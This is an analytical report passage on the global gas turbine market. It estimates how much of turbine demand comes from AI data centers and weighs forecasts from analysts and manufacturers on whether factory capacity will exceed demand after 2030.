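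The International Energy Agency (IEA) attributes about three quarters of the growth in data centers' electricity use through 2030 to AI facilities. If the same proportion applies to the 20 to 38% of turbine orders that come from data centers, AI accounts for roughly 15 to 30% of all turbine orders. The true share may be toward the upper end, because sites large enough to need their own power stations are often built for AI.

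### From data center load to turbines

A separate check starts from the electricity that data centers will use. They consumed about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 gigawatt-hours) in 2025, and in its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 the IEA projects about 1,000 TWh in 2030. Dividing the increase by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the additional average load:

515 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 59 GW

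59 GW ÷ 5 years ≈ 12 GW a year

No power plant runs at full output all year. If gas plants supplied all the new load and produced 70% of their maximum, developers would need more capacity:

12 GW ÷ 0.7 ≈ 17 GW a year

These figures give the capacity of whole power plants in gigawatts. If all the plants were combined-cycle, their gas turbines would total about 11 GW a year.

According to 王 and 徐, the property consultancy JLL expects data center capacity, the amount of computing equipment that data centers can power, to grow from about 103 GW in 2025 to 200 GW in 2030. This increase of 97 GW is compatible with the IEA's 59 GW, because JLL forecasts capacity and data centers use only part of it on average. The 485 TWh that they used in 2025 equals an average load of 55 GW, only about half of the 103 GW installed, since servers seldom all run at full power and operators leave room for growth.

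Capacity is the better basis for a site that makes its own power, since its turbines must cover the highest load. JLL's forecast comes to about 19 GW a year. Adding an assumed 20% for cooling and electrical losses raises that to about 23 GW.

Such a site also needs spare turbines, because it may have no grid to fall back on when one stops. A 400 MW data center that relies on a single 400 MW turbine needs a second one the same size. With 50 MW turbines, it needs eight plus one or two spares, which is another reason data centers buy small turbines. One spare for every four turbines in use would raise the requirement from 23 to 29 GW a year.

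| New power plants needed for data centers, GW a year | IEA forecast, plants at 70% of full output | JLL forecast, no spares | JLL forecast, one spare per four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas supplies all new load | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Gas supplies half | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Gas supplies a quarter | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The bottom two rows are more realistic for the world, since many data centers will draw on grids that get much of their power from coal, nuclear, hydro, wind and solar. Even the top row's highest figure, 29 GW, is below the 40 GW a year implied by Siemens Energy's outlook.

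Timing explains part of the difference. Under the IEA's forecast, meeting all the growth with gas would take 84 GW of turbines over five years. If developers rushed to order those turbines within three years, they would order 28 GW a year and then very little. Orders signed now also include turbines for 2031 and later, which will serve growth beyond the period of either forecast. Developers who start with bridge power and add larger turbines later order twice for the same load. Speculative projects and duplicate requests could explain more of the difference.

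US forecasts give a similar result. S&P Global expects US data centers to use about 700 TWh in 2035, up from around 100 TWh now. Meeting all of that growth with gas would require about 11 GW of new plants a year for nine years, at the same 70% capacity factor. Utilities' forecasts total about 1,350 TWh, which would require 23 GW a year. The demand shares imply that data centers accounted for at least 26 GW of US orders in 2025, more than twice the lower estimate.

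### Other buyers

Siemens Energy's base market of 70 to 80 GW would by itself use all of today's manufacturing capacity. There might still be a shortage even if data centers bought no turbines directly, although some of this base consists of utility orders that data centers have caused. Electricity demand is also growing for reasons other than data centers. The IEA expects world electricity use to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year between 2026 and 2030, compared with about 700 TWh a year in the past decade. Data centers account for only about 103 TWh, or 9%, of the annual increase.

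Cavada says Saudi Arabia orders more turbines than any country except the United States. By 2030 it plans to generate almost all of its electricity without oil, about half from gas and half from renewables. It could then export the crude oil it saves, and it has its own gas. In 2023 and 2024 it signed power purchase agreements or completed tenders for 15.6 GW of combined-cycle plants, which would need about 10 GW of gas turbines. It opened another round of tenders in July 2026. In neighboring Oman, Siemens Energy will supply turbines for two plants totaling 2.6 GW.

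Cavada ranks China third among the large sources of demand. Activity in Europe is at its lowest ever, although Germany has planned tenders for 9 GW of plants that can run when needed. McKinsey expects US owners to retire 50 to 75 GW of coal and other old thermal plants by 2030. Replacing them would create demand for turbines even if electricity use did not grow.

Wind and solar power also increase turbine orders in some places. Grid operators need plants that can start when the wind drops or after sunset, and Cavada expects gas plants to run much less but remain available. A turbine that averages 10% of its maximum output over a year supplies a seventh as much electricity as one of the same size that averages 70%, but order statistics count both equally. A country can therefore order many gigawatts of turbines while burning less gas.

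Much of the demand for turbines in Southeast Asia has not yet become orders. The region's six main markets plan about 53 GW of new gas-fired plants by 2030. Vietnam wants to have 37 GW in total by then, up from about 10 GW, but IEEFA found only two proposed projects there that had probably secured turbines. In the Philippines, projects totaling 10.7 GW were at an early stage and probably had no turbines secured. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that the volume going to data centers and the United States had led many other buyers to postpone their decisions. Some of those buyers could return if data centers ordered less, provided the buyers had not already turned to solar power and batteries.

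## Are the supply or the demand projections overstated?

Current orders probably overstate annual demand for turbines after 2030. Forecasts of new power plants imply demand of roughly 65 GW a year by then, compared with current orders of over 100 GW a year and announced manufacturing capacity of 102 GW a year. The capacity figures are less doubtful, although some of the expansion may arrive a year or two late.

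### Orders compared with new power plants

Luckow expects gas capacity additions worldwide to peak at 96 GW in 2030, then settle at around 60 GW a year until mid-century. North America drives the peak, with 85 GW of projects due to open through 2030. Asia, the Middle East and Africa account for most of the additions after that. Excluding spares, 60 GW of new plants a year would need at most 60 GW of turbines, about half the 110 to 120 GW a year in Siemens Energy's outlook.

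Longer waiting times could explain much of the difference. The consulting firm Charles River Associates found that recent projects took about 36 months from order to operation, according to S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026). Wood Mackenzie now gives lead times of six years. Suppose buyers need a steady 60 GW a year and the wait grows from three years to five. To keep their plants on schedule, they must order an extra two years' worth of turbines, or 120 GW. If they do this over two years, annual orders double:

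60 GW + (120 GW ÷ 2) = 120 GW a year

Orders then return to 60 GW, even though the number of plants never changed. If new factory capacity shortens the queue, orders drop below 60 GW for a while because buyers can wait longer before committing.

Wood Mackenzie expects developers to add 63 GW of gas-fired capacity from 2026 to 2030, and turbine orders to peak in 2026 as they secure the equipment. The 63 GW must be for the United States alone, because it comes from a report titled *The US gas turbine market* and GE Vernova by itself plans to ship more than that in five years. US buyers ordered 69 GW of turbines between January 2025 and March 2026, already more than those additions require. Some of these turbines are for plants that will open after 2030. The rest suggest either that Wood Mackenzie's forecast is too low or that some buyers have ordered turbines they will not need.

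### Duplicate requests and dropped reservations

A developer planning one 500 MW data center may ask three utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If each utility adds the full request to its forecast, the three forecasts include 1,500 MW of demand for a 500 MW project. The extra 1,000 MW inflates turbine orders only if utilities order turbines or reserve manufacturing slots before the developer chooses a site. Duplicate requests may help explain why US utilities' forecast of data center electricity use in 2035 is almost twice S&P Global's.

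There is little sign of excess turbine orders in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states. PJM has about 35% of the US data center market but accounted for only about 12% of US turbine orders in 2025, or roughly 6 GW. Charles River Associates, which forecasts data center demand for PJM, expects the region's power supply to fall about 30 GW short of its reserve requirement in the early 2030s. However, it warned in August 2026 that some data center demand could move to other regions if power became scarcer in PJM.

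Dropping a slot reservation costs far less than building an unneeded plant. Maxim Power's deposit was nonrefundable, as Root reported, but its size is not public. Suppose a buyer reserves turbines for a 1 GW combined-cycle plant with a deposit of 10% of their price. The plant needs about 0.67 GW of gas turbines, which would cost about $400 million at Wood Mackenzie's forecast price of $600 per kilowatt, so the deposit would be about $40 million. The whole plant would cost about $2.2 billion at 2025 US prices, according to 新浪网's *伯恩斯坦：AI电力狂潮下，这次燃气轮机周期和2000年不一样* (2026), an account of research by the brokerage Bernstein. A buyer whose data center falls through would rather lose the deposit than spend the rest.

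If a buyer abandons a slot today, the manufacturer can resell it, probably at a higher price. *Powering AI* (Leslie, Dillard and colleagues at Bernstein, 2026) reports that GE Vernova expected its orders in the first half of 2026 to be priced 10 to 20 percentage points higher than those of late 2025. In a slump, many buyers would withdraw at once and nobody would want their slots. GE Vernova is more exposed to this risk than Siemens Energy, which aims to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average.

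GE Vernova's contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank covers slightly less than 8 GW, or about 40% of a year's output at 20 GW per year, according to Prior, in *Wall Street Divided Over GE Vernova* (2026). SoftBank revised its US data center plans on November 10, 2026, but Strazik said on December 4 that the project was "moving forward".

A firm order may not become a working power plant. The site needs permits, a gas supply and usually a grid connection, and Luckow names slow permitting and connection among the main risks to his forecast. He adds that US data centers face growing local and state resistance. Penrod reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026) that Siemens Energy executives said in November that the US midterm elections were unlikely to slow data center orders. If opponents block a site after the turbine has left the factory, the owner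 can store, move or sell it. A sale could reduce later orders, because the buyer might otherwise have ordered a new turbine.

### Substitutes for new turbines

Engines and fuel cells could displace a few gigawatts of turbine orders a year. Bernstein expects data centers worldwide to add 20 to 34 GW of electricity demand annually through 2030, with gas supplying about half. Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells would therefore share 10 to 17 GW a year. Bernstein puts heavy-duty turbines' share of the market for large, permanent plants that data center operators pay for at about 75%. If engines and fuel cells took a quarter of all data center gas demand, turbine makers would lose about 3 to 4 GW a year.

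The planned growth of these alternatives is much larger than that. According to Sina, Caterpillar and the engine maker Cummins are together adding about 65 GW of engine capacity, and Bloom Energy is expanding its fuel cell capacity to 5 GW. Many of the engines will be backup generators, which do not replace turbines. Others will power a data center until its grid connection is ready. The owner can then move them to a new site, where they could displace a second turbine order.

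Used turbines matter less. The supplier PROENERGY will deliver 13 generator sets with overhauled aircraft-engine cores, totaling 650 MW, to the data center developer Crusoe by summer 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Displacing 10 GW of new turbines a year would take about 15 such contracts annually. The supply of old engines also limits sales of used turbines.

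Batteries could reduce turbine demand more after 2030. They cannot supply a data center around the clock by themselves, but they can replace turbines that run for only a few hours in the evening. If batteries displaced between a tenth and a quarter of the 60 GW of plants that Luckow expects each year, turbine makers would lose about 6 to 15 GW of annual sales.

### How busy would the factories be?

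If the world adds 60 GW of gas-fired plants a year and factories can build 102 GW of turbines, they would be about 59% used:

60 GW ÷ 102 GW ≈ 59%

This calculation needs corrections in both directions. If combined-cycle plants make up half of the additions, the 60 GW requires only 50 GW of gas turbines, because steam turbines supply the rest. But makers also sell turbines that don't appear in statistics on new power plants, including those that drive compressors or replace worn-out machines in existing plants. The table includes an assumed 15 GW a year for these uses, about half of the small-turbine capacity expected in 2030. New plants that replace retired ones are probably already in Luckow's figure, which covers all new capacity.

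| Annual demand after 2030 | Gas turbines needed, GW | Factory use at 102 GW | Factory use at 87 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GW of plants, no corrections | 60 | 59% | 69% |
| All plants combined-cycle | 40 | 39% | 46% |
| Half combined-cycle | 50 | 49% | 57% |
| Half combined-cycle, plus 15 GW for other uses | 65 | 64% | 75% |

The last row is the most realistic, and it leaves between a quarter and a third of capacity idle. Using all 102 GW of capacity under the same assumptions would take about 104 GW of new plants every year, more than Luckow expects even at the peak.

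The surplus would probably not appear before 2030. The 96 GW of plants opening that year would need about 80 GW of gas turbines, and other uses would need another 15 GW, for a total of 95 GW. Factories would have to ship most of these turbines in 2028 and 2029, while still expanding, so they would be running close to full capacity. Shipments would then start falling as the last of the new capacity opened.

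The makers' contracts point to a similar date. In mid-2026 the three largest makers had 157 GW of firm orders, and GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together had perhaps 90 GW of reservations. If the three companies' capacity rises steadily from 44 to 72 GW a year, they can build about 260 GW from mid-2026 through 2030. Firm orders would fill 60% of that, and reservations would raise the share to about 95%. The actual share is somewhat lower because some of these turbines are for delivery after 2030. A glut this decade would therefore require many customers to abandon their reservations.

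### Could the capacity figures be wrong?

A shortage of parts could delay the expansion. According to 新浪网, the American company Howmet has over half the market for the heat-resistant blades and vanes that turbines need, and has delayed GE Vernova and Siemens Energy in the past. The industry plans to raise annual capacity by about 9 GW each year, so a two-year delay would leave capacity at roughly 84 GW a year in 2030. That would postpone a glut, but demand of 65 GW a year would still use only 77% of that capacity.

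Some capacity figures also include steam turbines, such as Bernstein's forecast that Siemens Energy will nearly double its capacity to 31 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects Mitsubishi's capacity to double by 2028, whereas Bernstein expects it to grow 30% by then and perhaps another 50% later, for a compounded increase of 95%.

Makers could instead raise their targets again, as GE Vernova did twice between October 2025 and July 2026. The first increase, to 24 GW, came within two months, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025). GE Vernova also appears to have reached its 20 GW rate on time, which makes its later targets more believable.

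### How forecasts have changed

Forecasters have mostly had to raise their estimates of both demand and capacity since late 2025.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova's contracts at the end of 2025 | About 80 GW (December 2025) | 83 GW (actual) |
| GE Vernova's contracts at the end of 2026 | 100 GW (February 2026) | At least 130 GW (after the third quarter) |
| GE Vernova's new contracts, fourth quarter of 2026 | At least 13 GW | 15–20 GW (December 2026) |
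| GE Vernova's annual capacity | 24 GW in 2028 (December 2025) | 30 GW in 2030 (July 2026) |
| World market in 2026–27, Redburn | Low 80s of GW | Above 100 GW (March 2026) |
| World market per year, Siemens Energy | 90–100 GW | 110–120 GW (June 2026) |

The Redburn figures come from Investing.com's *Rothschild Redburn upgrades GE Vernova stock rating on AI demand* (2026). GE Vernova had forecast 100 GW for the end of 2026 and reached it by March of that year.

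Forecasters underestimated the boom, but this record is little guide to how long it will last. During 2017, GE had to cut its order forecast roughly in half. Planned capacity has also grown faster than forecast demand. Siemens Energy raised its market outlook by about a fifth, while GE Vernova's output target is now 50% above the 20 GW it planned in October 2025.

A few recent signs point to slower growth. Prior reports that the Austrian bank Erste Group downgraded GE Vernova's shares in November because it expected orders to grow more slowly in 2027. GE Vernova's better forecast for the fourth quarter may depend on its SoftBank contract. If the forecast 15 to 20 GW includes that contract, all other customers would sign 7 to 12 GW, around the 11 GW that GE Vernova signed in the weak third quarter.

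### The arguments for and against a glut

Simon Toyne, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, forecast on December 4, 2026 that substantial oversupply would last well into the 2030s. Toyne worries less about present demand than about the capacity the whole industry is adding, and sees GE Vernova's growth to 30 GW as a threat to the company's profit margins. Redburn, which had recommended buying GE Vernova nine months earlier, expects it to earn more than other analysts forecast through 2028 and less after that. Redburn upgraded Siemens Energy on the same day, arguing that investors had already allowed for lower margins there.

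Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research made a similar case in September, forecasting effective capacity of 104 to 113 GW in 2030–31 and orders of only 88 to 90 GW, according to 金融界's *GLJ给予GE Vernova(GEV.US)“卖出”评级* (2026). Those orders would fill 78 to 87% of capacity, a milder surplus than Luckow's forecast implies. In January, Ben Kallo of the investment bank Baird had warned of "potential oversupply" because of new competitors, as Root reported in *GE Vernova Stock Highlights Perennial Problem. Good Times Risk 'Oversupply.'* The new competitors include Boom Technology, which is developing a supersonic airliner, and the aircraft engine company FTAI Aviation.

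BloombergNEF warns that weaker power demand from AI, construction delays or cheaper batteries could leave factories underused, and notes that earlier slumps led to plant closures and bankruptcies.

Bernstein argued in June that investors were wrong to expect a repeat of the 2000s. Leslie and colleagues expect capacity to reach about 110 GW in 2030, but almost all of the growth comes from existing plants, which makers can scale back more cheaply than new ones. They expect demand to rise from about 96 GW in 2025 to 110 GW in 2030, matching that capacity. Bernstein still held this view in November, after Siemens Energy's shares had fallen by a quarter in three months, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Warum Siemens Energy nach dem Kursrutsch wieder gefragt ist* (2026).

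Being able to shut production lines cheaply would limit makers' losses in a slump, but it does not make a slump less likely. Makers with spare lines may also cut prices to keep them running. A stronger defense of their demand projections is that customers have paid to reserve slots. Makers also say demand extends beyond AI. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's Strazik described an increasingly diverse customer base in July. Siemens Energy said in November that high demand could last through 2035. Both companies benefit when customers believe that slots will stay scarce.

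Bernstein's total is balanced because a surplus of small turbines largely offsets a shortage of heavy-duty ones. It expects industrial and aeroderivative turbines to be oversupplied from 2027, by almost 19 GW in 2030. For heavy-duty turbines, it expects orders of 90 GW and supply of 66 GW in 2030, a shortage of about 24 GW. These estimates used GE Vernova's old target of 24 GW. If the extra 6 GW in the new target is all heavy-duty, the shortage falls to about 18 GW, and a 20% fall in heavy-duty orders would eliminate it.

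Forecasters disagree much more about demand than about capacity in 2030, which most put between 102 and 113 GW. Bernstein expects 110 GW of orders in 2030 and Johnson just under 90, while Luckow's forecast of new plants implies about 65 GW of turbines a year after the peak. Bernstein's figure could be right for 2030 and still be too high for the following decade, particularly if buyers are ordering early because the queue is long.
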